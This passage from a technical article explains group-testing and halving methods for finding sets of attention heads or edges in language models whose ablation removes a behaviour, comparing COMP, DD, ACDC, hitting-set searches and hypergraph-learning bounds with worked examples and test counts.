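A non-adaptive design can also guarantee the right answer if it is k-disjunct, which means that for any k components and any other component, at least one pool contains the other component and none of the k. If at most k components are responsible, every irrelevant component then appears in a negative test, so COMP returns exactly the responsible ones.

Aldridge and colleagues mention a construction by Kautz and Singleton that uses Reed–Solomon codes, which also correct errors on compact discs. For the running example, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

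1. Give each head its own quadratic a + bx + cx², with a, b and c between 0 and 10, and calculate modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11). There are 11³ = 1,331 such quadratics, enough for 1,024 heads.
2. For each x from 0 to 10 and each possible value y, form a pool of all the heads whose quadratic equals y at x. This makes 121 pools, and each head is in 11 of them.
3. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of x, so two heads share at most two pools. Five responsible heads can therefore account for at most ten of another head's 11 pools, and at least one of its tests is negative.

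So 121 tests identify any five heads with certainty, fewer than the 144 that COMP needs for 95% confidence with Bernoulli pools. The advantage disappears as k grows. For ten responsible heads, the same construction modulo 23, with 21 values of x, takes 483 tests, about four times as many. The number of tests given by the formula for COMP with Bernoulli pools only doubles, from 94 to 188.

All worst-case designs share this quadratic growth. In *Group Testing on General Set-Systems*, Gonen, Langberg and Sprintson (2022) list the known limits: a constant multiple of k² log n tests is enough, and at least about k² log n/log k are necessary unless testing each component individually takes fewer. Hu and Zhang (2026) recently proved a more precise result in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, showing that a k-disjunct design with fewer tests than components needs at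 least (k + 1)² tests.

For five responsible heads, this bound is only 36 tests, less than the counting bound. For 31 it is 1,024, so with 31 or more responsible heads, no disjunct design for 1,024 heads uses fewer tests than ablating them one at a time. A much older bound, (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, ruled out a saving only for 44 or more responsible heads. Shortly before the current bound was proved, Huang and Liu (2026) lowered this threshold to 32 by proving a bound of k² + k + 2 in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*.

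### How a joint cause defeats both decoders

Now suppose that, in the example with eight components, the behaviour disappears only when D and F are both off. Only pool 3 contains both, so test 3 is positive and the other five are negative. Test 4 contains F without D and test 5 contains D without F, so COMP clears both components. The negative tests also clear A, B, C, E and G, so COMP reports the only component left, H, which is only in pool 3.

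DD reports H as definitely responsible because H is the only remaining candidate in test 3. COMP has missed both members of the pair and DD has reported an irrelevant component, which are the errors that each is supposed to rule out. Searching for the smallest set that explains the outcomes also gives H. All three methods assume that a negative test clears every component in its pool, which is false for pairs. One more test, with H ablated alone, would expose the mistake.

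Every component except H is in two pools. If H had also been in pool 6, test 6 would have ruled it out, leaving no candidate to explain the positive result of test 3. The researcher would then at least have known that the response model was wrong. If the pair had been C and F, which share no pool, all six tests would have been negative, wrongly suggesting that no component matters to the behaviour. The same is true of 16 of the 28 possible pairs in this design.

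With 1,024 heads and 94 Bernoulli pools at p = 1/6, a jointly responsible pair will most likely produce contradictory results. Each head in the pair is in about 13 pools without the other, and those tests are all negative, so COMP almost certainly clears both. The pair shares 2.6 pools on average, and at least one in 93% of designs. The researcher would then typically see two or three positive tests among the 94 with no candidate to explain them, and might well dismiss them as noise.

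The pair is even easier to overlook if the network also contains five heads that each break the behaviour alone. A pool reveals the pair only if it contains both members and none of the five, and about 35% of designs have no such pool. In those designs, the outcomes are the same as they would be without the pair, so a researcher who finds the five heads can explain every test and has no reason to look for more.

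Running more tests of the same kind makes these contradictions more likely to appear, but it also gives COMP more chances to clear the two heads it should report. The 121-pool design never fails for up to five single heads, but if the only cause is a pair, it fails for all 523,776 possible pairs. Two heads share at most two of their 11 pools, so at most two tests are positive and every head is in at least nine negative tests. COMP therefore clears every head and returns an empty set.

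## Finding one jointly responsible set by repeated halving

Finding a jointly responsible pair takes only about twice as many tests as finding a single responsible head, if the researcher can choose each test after seeing the previous result. Plain halving misses any pair split between the halves. To avoid this, the researcher can take every pool from the start of one fixed list, so that each longer pool contains all the shorter ones.

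### The procedure

Suppose the response is monotone and ablating all n components removes the behaviour. A prefix is the first few components on the list. The search then has four steps:

1. List the components in any order. By halving, find the shortest prefix whose ablation gives a positive test.
2. Record the last component of that prefix and keep it ablated from now on.
3. Ablate the recorded components alone. If the test is positive, stop and return them.
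4. Otherwise, repeat the search among the components listed before the one just recorded, adding all recorded components to every pool.

Halving works here because, when the response is monotone, a prefix that tests positive still tests positive when it is lengthened. The result therefore switches from negative to positive exactly once as the prefix grows, and each test halves the range of positions where the switch can be.

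In the earlier example with eight components, A to H, the behaviour is lost only when D and F are both off. With six fixed pools, both COMP and DD reported H, which is irrelevant. Repeated halving finds D and F in seven tests.

| Test | Components ablated | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | negative | the shortest positive prefix ends at E, F, G or H |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | positive | it ends at E or F |
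| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | negative | it ends at F, so record F |
| 4 | F | negative | F needs a partner among A to E |
| 5 | A, B, C and F | negative | the next prefix ends at D or E |
| 6 | A, B, C, D and F | positive | it ends at D, so record D |
| 7 | D and F | positive | the set is complete |

Angluin and Chen (2006), in *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, describe an equivalent search for groups of chemicals that react together. Their search starts with every chemical in the tube and removes some, which amounts to searching the list from the other end. It works even if the size of the group is unknown.

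### Why the recorded set is minimal

The recorded set is positive, because the last test checked it. We still have to show that leaving out any one member makes the test negative.

Let c₁, c₂, …, cₛ be the members in the order the search recorded them. When the search recorded cᵢ, it had already established that ablating c₁ to cᵢ₋₁ together with everything listed before cᵢ gives a negative test, since otherwise a shorter prefix would have been enough. The search records members in reverse list order, so those recorded after cᵢ are all listed before it. The recorded set without cᵢ therefore lies inside a negative pool, and by monotonicity it and all its subsets are negative.

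Each round takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests, plus one to check the recorded components. Finding a set of s components therefore takes at most s(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) tests.

If there are several minimal ablation sets, the search returns one whose last member comes earliest in the list, because the first round stops as soon as some set is complete. A researcher who already suspects certain heads can put them first, and a second run with another order may find a different set.

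### One pair among 1,024 heads

If the researcher knows that exactly one pair is responsible, the checks are unnecessary. Finding the later member among 1,023 possible positions takes at most ten tests, and finding its partner among up to 1,023 positions takes at most ten more. The total is at most 20 tests, one above the counting bound of 19. At ten seconds per test, 20 tests take just over three minutes, compared with two months for testing all the pairs.

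The small excess comes from uneven splits. The first test ablates 512 heads and is positive only if both members of the pair are among them. This holds for a quarter of all pairs, so the test yields 0.81 bits of information instead of one. Ablating 724 heads first would split the pairs almost evenly.

The bounds for larger sets are also fairly close to the minimum:

| Heads in the set | Tests if the size is known | Tests if it is unknown | Counting bound for that size |
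|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 44 |

The main drawback is waiting, since each test depends on the one before. With 31 machines, a researcher can test 31 places to cut the list at once, so each round leaves only a thirty-second of it. Finding a pair then takes four rounds and 124 tests. Angluin and Chen also give a randomised version in which the number of rounds depends on the number and size of the hidden groups, not on the number of components.

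A pair is also easy to verify, because it takes only two further tests to ablate each member alone. If both tests are negative, the pair is a minimal ablation set, whether or not the response is monotone elsewhere. The same check for five heads requires testing all 30 smaller non-empty subsets. A harder practical problem is that the first test switches off half the model's heads, and may destroy the behaviour simply because so many are off. A later section covers this problem.

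### One-by-one deletion

A simpler search uses the reduction described earlier for any positive pool. It starts with every component ablated and switches components back on one at a time, ablating a component again if the behaviour returns. If the response is monotone, one pass leaves a minimal ablation set.

Deletion always takes n tests (1,024 in the running example), however small the set. Halving takes up to 11 tests per member, so it can take more than 1,024 only if the set has more than 93 members.

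Circuit discovery usually runs deletion in the opposite direction, starting with the intact model and ablating one part after another for as long as the behaviour survives. The aim is a minimal sufficient set, or minimal circuit, which preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated and has no smaller subset that does the same. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass finds such a set if the response is monotone. Without monotonicity, even repeated passes, which can require on the order of n² tests, guarantee only that no single component can be removed. In their toy network with cancelling components, the circuit {1, 2, 3} fails when any one member is missing, but removing 2 and 3 together preserves the behaviour because component 1 suffices alone.

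### ACDC and its successors

ACDC, the 2023 method that works backwards from the output, is a deletion pass over edges. In one experiment, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

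The proof for deletion does not apply to ACDC, because its rule for removing an edge has no fixed cut-off for the total damage. ACDC measures how far the circuit's predictions diverge from the full model's, and removes an edge if doing so increases this divergence by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, ACDC would remove a hundred edges that each add 0.04, for a total increase of 4.0.

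ACDC was also sensitive to its settings. On two tiny networks built to run known programs, it did poorly when the replacement values came from other inputs, but recovered the exact circuit when they were zero. On the Mary-and-John task, it found the heads that make the right answer less likely only when the threshold was very small. Such heads violate monotonicity because ablating them can strengthen the behaviour.

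If the cut-off is fixed and the response is monotone, halving could do the same job as deletion in far fewer runs. The researcher would look for the shortest prefix of the list of edges that preserves the behaviour when all other edges are ablated. Finding a circuit of 68 edges among 32,000 would take at most 68 × 16 = 1,088 tests, compared with 32,000 for deletion, which tests each edge once.

Researchers have instead reduced the computation needed by estimating effects from gradients, without testing each edge separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAP-IG, published in 2024, the state of the art among intervention-based methods and uses it as the benchmark for a new method. EAP-IG refines the EAP method described earlier by averaging gradients over several points between the original and the replacement input. This makes it less likely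 to miss a component whose effect has levelled off because a substitute is active. But it still gives each edge a single score, so it doesn't show which edges can replace each other.

### The same search in debugging and constraint solving

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to find the part that causes the crash. Delta debugging removes large chunks of the input, then smaller ones, and undoes any removal that stops the crash. Its basic form guarantees only that removing any single remaining piece would stop the crash. Repeated deletion gives the same guarantee when the response is not monotone.

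QuickXplain comes from constraint solving, where a user may have hundreds of requirements that cannot all hold and wants to find a small group that conflicts on its own. Adding requirements never resolves a conflict, so the property of conflicting is monotone. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) explains that the method finds a minimal subset for any monotone property. QuickXplain splits the requirements in two and searches each half while holding part of the other fixed.

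QuickXplain also accepts a background, a set of requirements that stay in force throughout. In a network, the background would be heads that the researcher keeps ablated. With the three name movers of GPT-2 small as the background, the researcher could search the other 141 heads for a minimal set of backups whose ablation removes the behaviour. The result would be minimal only given that background, so a name mover might still be unnecessary.

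### How circuits and ablation sets determine each other

A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Under a monotone response, the minimal circuits are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal ablation sets. This is because keeping only the components in C preserves the behaviour if the ablated remainder contains no complete minimal ablation set, which means that C includes at least one member of every such set. The relation also holds in reverse, since ablating a pool removes the behaviour exactly when the pool includes a member of every minimal circuit.

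Suppose a behaviour needs A, and also needs either B alone or C and D together.

| Minimal circuits | Minimal ablation sets |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A} |
| {A, C, D} | {B, C} |
| | {B, D} |

Each circuit shares a component with each ablation set, and no circuit can lose a member without missing one of them.

This relation helps a researcher find further sets. Suppose the search has found {A} and {B, C}. Their minimal hitting sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Keeping only A and C means ablating B and D, and this test is positive. Since the pool {B, D} contains neither of the known sets, it must contain a new one, and halving the pool finds {B, D}. The minimal hitting sets of the longer list are {A, B} and {A, C, D}, and keeping either one alone preserves the behaviour.

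The list is now complete. If an unlisted minimal ablation set existed, the components outside it would include a member of every listed set, so they would contain one of these hitting sets. Keeping only that hitting set would ablate the whole unlisted set, and the behaviour would disappear.

The drawback is that each hitting set needs its own test, and there can be many. The earlier example of three parallel pathways has three minimal circuits but 1,000 minimal ablation sets, and a network with the reverse structure has 1,000 minimal circuits. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) combines the halving step with a different way of listing all the sets, which the next section describes.

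If there is only one minimal ablation set, the behaviour survives whenever at least one of its members is left on, so the search becomes ordinary group testing on the heads that stay on. The design with 121 pools fails for every pair when the researcher ablates each pool, but it identifies any single set of up to five heads when the researcher keeps each pool on and ablates the rest. Each of these tests would have to ablate about 930 of the 1,024 heads.

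### Finding a smallest set

A minimal set is not always the smallest one. In the toy network, components 2 and 4 together form a minimal circuit, although component 1 alone also forms a circuit. Halving and deletion both return some minimal set, which may be much larger than the smallest.

Finding the smallest responsible set can take far more tests than finding a minimal one, even when the response is monotone. Suppose ablating any three of the 1,024 heads removes a behaviour, and so does ablating one particular pair. Every pool of three or more heads is positive and gives no information about the pair, so the researcher has to test pairs individually, up to 523,775 of them. Halving finds a minimal set in at most 33 tests, but that set will probably be a triple.

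Hadad and colleagues use hitting sets to search for the smallest circuit. Their algorithm ablates every set of components up to a chosen size, records the sets whose ablation breaks the behaviour, and computes a smallest hitting set for them. No circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, so if it also preserves the behaviour, it is a smallest circuit. They tested sets of up to three neurons in a digit-reading network with 31 neurons, and some runs produced a provably smallest circuit. That network has 4,991 such sets, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 179 million sets of up to three heads.

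Each of their tests proves that the behaviour survives over a continuous range of inputs, whereas an ordinary test runs the model on a few examples. In a separate comparison on digits, with deletion as the search method and zero as the replacement value, only 19% of the circuits found from examples preserved the behaviour under all small changes to the input. All of the proven circuits preserved it, and they averaged 16 neurons instead of 13. But the proofs are slow, and the largest network they examined had 72 components.

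### Few tests and little computation

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation such searches require when a program has full access to the network. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether zeroing some set of at most u neurons changes the output for one given input. Checking a proposed set takes a single run, but no algorithm can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, for small sets, and when a set slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable.

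This is consistent with the short search by halving, which assumes a monotone response and accepts any minimal set, whereas Adolfi and colleagues allow arbitrary networks and limit the size of the set. For circuits, they also define an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which preserves the behaviour and has at least one known component whose removal breaks it. Halving finds one in about log₂ n tests, using the same procedure as the first round of the prefix search. This round works without monotonicity because, somewhere between a prefix that preserves the behaviour and one that removes it, a single component must change the result. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC produces useful results partly because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many superfluous parts. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a fully minimal circuit when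 its size is not limited.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Listing hitting sets may take few tests but a lot of computing between them, while deletion takes many tests and almost no other computing. A single test can also be hard if its result has to hold for every possible input. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the inputs of a decision system: checking that one input is unnecessary in every permitted case is computationally hard (coNP-complete). In one of the paper's examples, a digit classifier reads an image in 16 blocks. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test images, but 15 are needed to reproduce them on every possible image. An ablation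 set found with 100 maths problems may likewise be minimal only for those problems.

Exhaustive search is practical when there are few candidates, even in a large network. Adolfi and colleagues show this for checking whether any small subset of a given group of neurons breaks a behaviour. Yavuz, for example, tested every subset of 12 neurons, but a group of 20 would have about a million subsets.

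## Finding every jointly responsible set: complex group testing

Repeated halving finds one minimal ablation set, but a behaviour can have several, and a researcher needs all of them to predict which ablations will remove the behaviour. The number of tests needed to find them all depends on how many sets there are, how they overlap and how much they differ in size.

### The model and its other names

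Complex group testing assumes there are up to m unknown sets of components, each with at most r members. A test is positive if its pool contains every member of at least one set. When r = 1, this is ordinary group testing, in which each responsible component breaks the behaviour alone. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) describes complex group testing as one of the most general variants of group testing. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* (2019) generalises it further, so that a test is positive if its pool contains at least a certain number of members of one set.

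Biologists, learning theorists and graph theorists have all worked on this problem, using different terms. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) traces the group-testing version to David Torney, who in 1999 called the unknown sets "positive subsets". The table lists the equivalent terms in the three main versions.

| Ablation | Hidden hypergraph | Monotone DNF formula |
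|---|---|---|
| component | vertex | variable |
| minimal ablation set | edge | term |
| pool | chosen set of vertices | the variables set to 1 |
| positive test | the chosen set contains a whole edge | the formula is true |

Here an edge is a set of components, not a connection inside the network. If every edge has two members, the hypergraph is an ordinary graph. The three versions differ only in terminology, so a bound proved for one holds for the other two.

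All three versions require that no set contain another. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* gives the simplest example of a list that breaks this rule, one containing both {1} and {1, 2}. Any pool with components 1 and 2 is positive because of component 1, so no test can show whether {1, 2} is on the list. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) therefore includes the condition in its definition. Minimal ablation sets always satisfy it, because no smaller part of a minimal set removes the behaviour.

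### Bounds that seem to conflict

The table gives the values of the main bounds for 1,024 heads, with ten sets of up to two, three or five heads and with 226 sets of up to five.

| Bound | Formula | m = 10, r = 2 | m = 10, r = 3 | m = 10, r = 5 | m = 226, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least for any method, by counting | log₂ of the number of ways to choose m sets of r heads | 169 | 253 | 409 | 8,290 |
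| Least for any method, worst mix of sizes | about (2m/r)^(r/2) | 8 | 26 | 31 | 99,999 |
| Enough for an adaptive method when n is huge | m·r·log₂ n | 200 | 300 | 500 | 11,300 |
| Order needed by fixed pools that never fail | N(m, r)·log₂ n | 1,300 | 4,600 | 39,000 | 375 billion |
| Enough for fixed pools if the sets are placed at random | e·r·m·ln n | 377 | 565 | 942 | 21,300 |

The second row uses the exact form of the bound, given below. The fourth leaves out a constant factor, and N(m, r) is defined below. In the last column, 11,300 tests are enough in one row and at least 99,999 are necessary in another. Both figures are correct, because the theorems behind them describe different situations.

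### How small sets can hide a large one

The figure of 99,999 comes from an example with 50 heads in five groups of ten. Ablating any two heads from the same group removes the behaviour, which gives 45 pairs per group and 225 in all. The 226th set has one head from each group, and the researcher does not know which five heads it contains.

A pool that contains two heads from one group is positive whether or not it contains the hidden set, so the researcher has to ablate at most one head per group to learn anything about that set. Such a pool can check only one of the 10⁵ possible sets of five. In the worst case, the researcher needs 99,999 tests, all negative, to narrow the possibilities to one, even if they know the 50 heads and all 225 pairs from the start.

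With r groups of k heads, the same construction has r·k(k − 1)/2 + 1 sets and requires k^r − 1 tests. Since k is about √(2m/r), this is about (2m/r)^(r/2) tests. Angluin and Chen attribute the difficulty to the sets differing in size. If all sets have r members, they can find the whole list in a number of tests proportional to m, although the bound includes a factor of 2^(4r), which is 256 for pairs and about a million for sets of five. If the largest set has Δ more members than the smallest, the number of tests grows in the worst case as m^(1 + Δ/2), and they prove that no method can improve on this exponent.

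A few large sets can also make another set hard to find. Suppose there are four sets of ten heads, no two of which share a head, and a fifth set contains nine heads from each of them. The only informative pool leaves on exactly the four heads missing from the fifth set, and there are 10⁴ ways to choose those. Abasi and colleagues prove a general bound of this type, about (r/m)^(m − 1) when r is much larger than m. Their simplest algorithm is the hitting-set search from the previous section, which takes on the order of r^(m − 1) tests, plus those for halving.

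There is no obvious reason for a trained network to contain the 50-head arrangement, in which losing one head from each group is harmless except for a single combination. But a milder version is likely, in which a head that breaks the behaviour when ablated alone makes every pool containing it positive and so hides any larger set in those pools. The researcher can find all such heads with 1,024 single ablations and leave them out of later pools.

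### An adaptive search for the whole list

The adaptive figure in the table comes from D'yachkov and colleagues, whose algorithm collects individual members of the sets and then works out how they combine:

1. Take a positive pool that contains none of the sets found so far (at the start, all components). Halve it to find a component that belongs to some responsible set and is not yet on the list of members.
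2. Test every combination of up to r listed members, skipping those that contain a known set, and record the sets that this reveals.
3. Ablate all components outside the known sets, together with some members of the known sets that do not complete any of them. Try every such choice. If one gives a positive test, its pool contains a new set, so return to step 1. If none does, the list is complete.

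Halving takes about log₂ n tests to find each member, and there are at most m·r members. Steps 2 and 3 can take many tests, but the number depends only on m and r. If m and r stay fixed while n grows, halving eventually accounts for nearly all the tests, and the total approaches m·r·log₂ n, which grows at the same rate as the counting bound.

With 1,024 heads, log₂ n is only 10, so most of the tests come from the other steps. Suppose the researcher has found ten pairs with no head in common and wants to confirm that there are no other sets. Because the response is monotone, the researcher only needs to test the largest pools in step 3, which ablate every head except one from each pair. There are still 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such pools, and each leaves only ten of the model's heads on.

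This also resolves the contradiction in the table. In the 50-head arrangement, steps 2 and 3 include the search for the hidden set. For 226 sets of up to five members, m·r·log₂ n exceeds 99,999 only with more than 10²⁶ components. D'yachkov and colleagues' formula is accurate in that range, but it leaves out most of the tests for a model of realistic size.

Pairs are much easier to find, because the sets all have the same size once the researcher has removed the heads that act alone. *Non-Adaptive Learning of Sparse Erdős–Rényi Graphs via Affine Splitting* (Ta, 2026) cites an adaptive method from 2002 that finds any m pairs, however they overlap, in m·log₂(P/m) + O(m) tests, where P is the number of candidate pairs. For ten pairs among 1,024 heads, the leading term is 157.

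### Fixing all the pools in advance

If the researcher fixes every pool beforehand, each responsible set needs a pool that contains it but no other complete responsible set. A cover-free design guarantees this. For any r components and any m others, it has at least one pool that contains all of the r and none of the m. With r = 1, this is the disjunct design described earlier. The decoder is a version of COMP that clears combinations instead of single components. It rules out every combination inside a negative pool, then reports each remaining combination that doesn't contain a smaller remaining one.

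*Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* gives the number of tests that such designs need, up to a constant factor, as N(m, r)·log n, where

N(m, r) = C(m + r, r) · (m + r) / log₂ C(m + r, r)

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Random pools come close to this if each component enters with probability r/(m + r). For ten pairs that probability is one sixth, and only about one pool in 223 contains a given pair and none of ten other given heads. As r grows, such pools quickly become rarer, which is why the table goes from 1,300 tests for ten pairs to 39,000 for ten sets of up to five.

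According to Ta, a non-adaptive method needs on the order of m² log n tests for the worst arrangement of m responsible pairs, until that number of tests reaches n², even if the method may sometimes fail. By contrast, in the ordinary model, accepting a small risk of failure stops the number of tests from growing quadratically with the number of responsible items.

The reason is that pairs can share heads. Suppose head U forms a responsible pair with each of ten partners, head V does so with ten others, and the researcher wants to know whether U and V are also a responsible pair. A test can show this only if its pool contains U and V and none of the 20 partners. At the best pool size, about one random pool in 814 meets this condition. If the 21 pairs had no heads in common, one pool in 56 would contain a given pair and no other complete pair.

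Such stars can arise naturally. If U alone can do what a chain of ten heads does together, then ablating U and any one head in the chain removes the behaviour, which gives ten pairs that all contain U.

Splitting the tests into two or three rounds, and using earlier results to choose later tests, avoids most of the extra tests. *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries* (2018) lists randomised methods for finding m pairs among n components that need on the order of m² log n tests in one round, m^(4/3) log n in two and m log n in three. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000, 215 and 100 tests for ten pairs among 1,024 heads. A researcher with many processors could therefore run the tests in three large parallel batches.

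### Sets placed at random

The last row of the table is for the case where the responsible sets have no particular arrangement. In Austhof and colleagues' model, r is fixed and known, and every set of r components is responsible with the same small probability q, independently of the others. This is the hypergraph version of the Erdős–Rényi random graph. The expected number of responsible sets is m = q·C(n, r).

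Under this assumption, ordinary random pools work well. Each component enters a pool with probability p, chosen so that p^r = 1/m. A pool then contains one responsible set on average, and about 37% of pools contain none and test negative. A given irrelevant combination is in a particular pool with probability 1/m, so a test clears it with probability about 1/(em). There are fewer than n^r such combinations, and e·r·m·ln n tests are enough to clear nearly all of them. Unlike the worst-case bound, this number is proportional to m.

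For ten pairs among 1,024 heads, each pool holds about 324 heads and the formula gives 377 tests, which is somewhat too few at this size. If the ten pairs have no head in common, COMP still reports 1.7 wrong pairs on average after 377 tests. With about 500 tests, the average falls below 0.05, so COMP returns exactly the right ten pairs at least 95% of the time. At ten seconds each, 500 tests take less than an hour and a half.

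Larger sets need larger pools, because a small pool would rarely contain a whole set. For ten sets of five heads, each pool holds about 646 of the 1,024 heads, which adds to the risk of unrelated damage.

COMP also has to examine every possible combination, which is easy for 523,776 pairs and feasible for 178 million triples, but much harder for 9.3 trillion sets of five. Austhof and colleagues also adapted the DD decoder, which needs somewhat fewer tests but takes at least as long because it starts with the same clearing step. Their other algorithm avoids examining every combination by isolating one set at a time.

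### A single set reduces to ordinary group testing

Searching for a single set becomes ordinary group testing if the researcher leaves each pool on, ablates everything else and counts the behaviour's survival as a positive result. Austhof and colleagues prove that this conversion works in both directions without changing the number of tests or the decoding time.

The earlier example in which both decoders gave wrong answers shows how this works. It has six pools for eight components, and the behaviour disappears only when D and F are both off.

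| Components left on | Behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | disappears | neither is in the set |
| B, C | disappears | neither is in the set |
| D, F, H | survives | at least one is in the set |
| E, F | survives | at least one is in the set |
| A, D, G | survives | at least one is in the set |
| B, E, G | disappears | none is in the set |

The three runs in which the behaviour disappears rule out A, B, C, E and G. F is then the only candidate left in the fourth run and D the only one in the fifth, so DD correctly returns D and F.

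The conversion fails if there are several sets, because leaving on one member of one set does not preserve the behaviour when another set is completely off. The researcher therefore has to find a part of the network that contains exactly one set.

### Bundles, multiplicity tests and location tests

Austhof and colleagues find every jointly responsible set by adapting a group-testing algorithm named GROTESQUE, which uses random groups of components called bundles. The researcher leaves all components outside the bundle on, so a set can have an effect only if it is completely inside. The procedure has three stages, illustrated here with ten pairs among 1,024 heads.

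1. **Form the bundles.** Each component enters each bundle with probability (2m)^(−1/r), which puts about 229 heads in a bundle. The aim is for every responsible pair to be the only complete pair in at least one bundle. About one bundle in 32 achieves this for a given pair, and 166 bundles achieve it for all ten pairs with 95% probability.
2. **Run a multiplicity test on each bundle.** This estimates whether the bundle contains no set, one set or several. The researcher ablates random parts of the bundle, including each component with probability e^(−1/r), so that a given set is completely off in 1/e, or 37%, of the runs. If no run removes the behaviour, the bundle contains no set. A share near 37% indicates one set. With two or more pairs the expected share is at least 51%, so a cut-off of 44% separates the cases.
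3. **Run a location test on each bundle with one set.** The researcher uses the conversion above, leaving part of the bundle on and ablating the rest of it. The location test that Austhof and colleagues use takes on the order of r² log² n tests.

The pools don't depend on earlier results, so the researcher can run all three stages at once, then ignore the location tests for bundles that contain no set or more than one. The list of reported sets is correct if every set is the only one in at least one bundle and all the multiplicity and location tests succeed.

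The total is of order r·m·log² m + r²·m·log m·log² n tests, and decoding takes only slightly longer than reading the results. This saves computation but needs many more tests. Distinguishing 37% from 51% with a 1% risk of error takes 506 tests per bundle by Austhof and colleagues' formula, or about 84,000 for 166 bundles. COMP needs about 500 tests in total for the same ten pairs, and a computer can check half a million pairs against them in seconds. The shares are also closer together for larger sets. With sets of five, two sets may raise the share only from 37% to 43%, so each multiplicity test takes about 2,400 runs.

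An ablation test runs a whole language model, while a decoding step is a simple lookup, so COMP is the better choice for studying pairs or triples of heads. Bundles are worth considering only when there are too many combinations to list.

### Faster decoding by splitting blocks

More recent algorithms reduce the computation without this increase in the order of the number of tests. They apply the idea of halving to pools fixed in advance. *A Fast Binary Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Erdős–Rényi Graphs* (Ta and Scarlett, 2025) developed the method for pairs, and *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) extended it to triples.

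For example, to find 27 responsible triples among 729 components, the researcher divides the components into three blocks of 243, then keeps splitting each block into three until every block is a single component. This gives six levels, with 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729 blocks. At each level, the researcher repeatedly distributes the blocks at random among a fixed number of pools, always keeping the components of a block together. All the tests can run at the same time.

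The decoder starts with the largest blocks and keeps a list of block triples that might contain a responsible set. It deletes a block triple if some negative pool contains all three blocks. Each block in a surviving triple contains three smaller blocks, which makes nine in total, and the decoder adds all 84 ways of choosing three of those nine to the list for the next level. It needs all 84 because a responsible triple may have two or three members in the same block. At the last level, it reports the triples of single components that no negative pool has ruled out.

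Decoding never discards a responsible triple, because every pool that contains one is positive. However, too many irrelevant triples can survive and make the list unmanageable. Blocks that contain a complete responsible set make this more likely, because all their pools are positive and so rule out no triples. Pham and Ta prove that, for randomly placed triples, the list stays short with high probability. The method needs on the order of m log n tests, as COMP does. Its decoding time is roughly of order m^(5/3) log n, with an extra factor of log² m when responsible triples are relatively rare, whereas COMP's is at least of order n³.

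For pairs, Ta reduced the decoding time to order m log n, the same as the number of tests. Ta and Scarlett's basic decoder must search for the pools that two blocks share. Ta avoids this search by giving each block its own straight line in modular arithmetic, much as the earlier design with 121 pools gave each head its own quadratic. Two lines with different slopes cross at exactly one point, so the decoder can calculate which pool contains both blocks and look up only that pool's result.

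These results concern growth rates, and the constants in Pham and Ta's proof are too large for practical use. At each level, the proof requires at least 155⁴·m tests, or 577 million for each responsible triple, which is more than the 178 million triples of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Smaller constants may well work, but the theorem does not cover them. Faster decoding would matter most for searches over connections, because the 32,000 edges that ACDC examined in GPT-2 small form about 5.5 trillion triples, too many to list conveniently.

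Sets of more than three are another obstacle. With sets of five, the same splitting rule replaces each surviving combination with 53,130 smaller ones. Pham and Ta leave open how to decode efficiently for larger sets and for tests with errors.

### Whether responsible sets in networks overlap

All the random-placement results depend on the sets being scattered. If ten pairs are drawn at random from 1,024 heads, there is about an 84% chance that no two pairs share a head. *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a fixed number and size of sets, the proportion of arrangements without overlap approaches 100% as the number of components, n, grows.

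They use this to find almost all arrangements in two rounds, with about m·r·log₂ n tests. In the first round, the researcher tries random ways of dividing the components into m parts until every part tests positive, so each contains one set. In the second round, the conversion to ordinary group testing finds the set in each part. A random division works one time in eight for two pairs but about four times in 10¹⁴ for ten pairs, so the method is practical only for very short lists.

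Most structures that would give a network several minimal ablation sets would make those sets overlap. In the earlier example, where ablating any three of five similar heads removes the behaviour, each head belongs to six of the ten minimal sets. The sets have no members in common when a behaviour needs several separate functions and each function has its own group of substitutes. This structure is plausible, but it is only one possibility.

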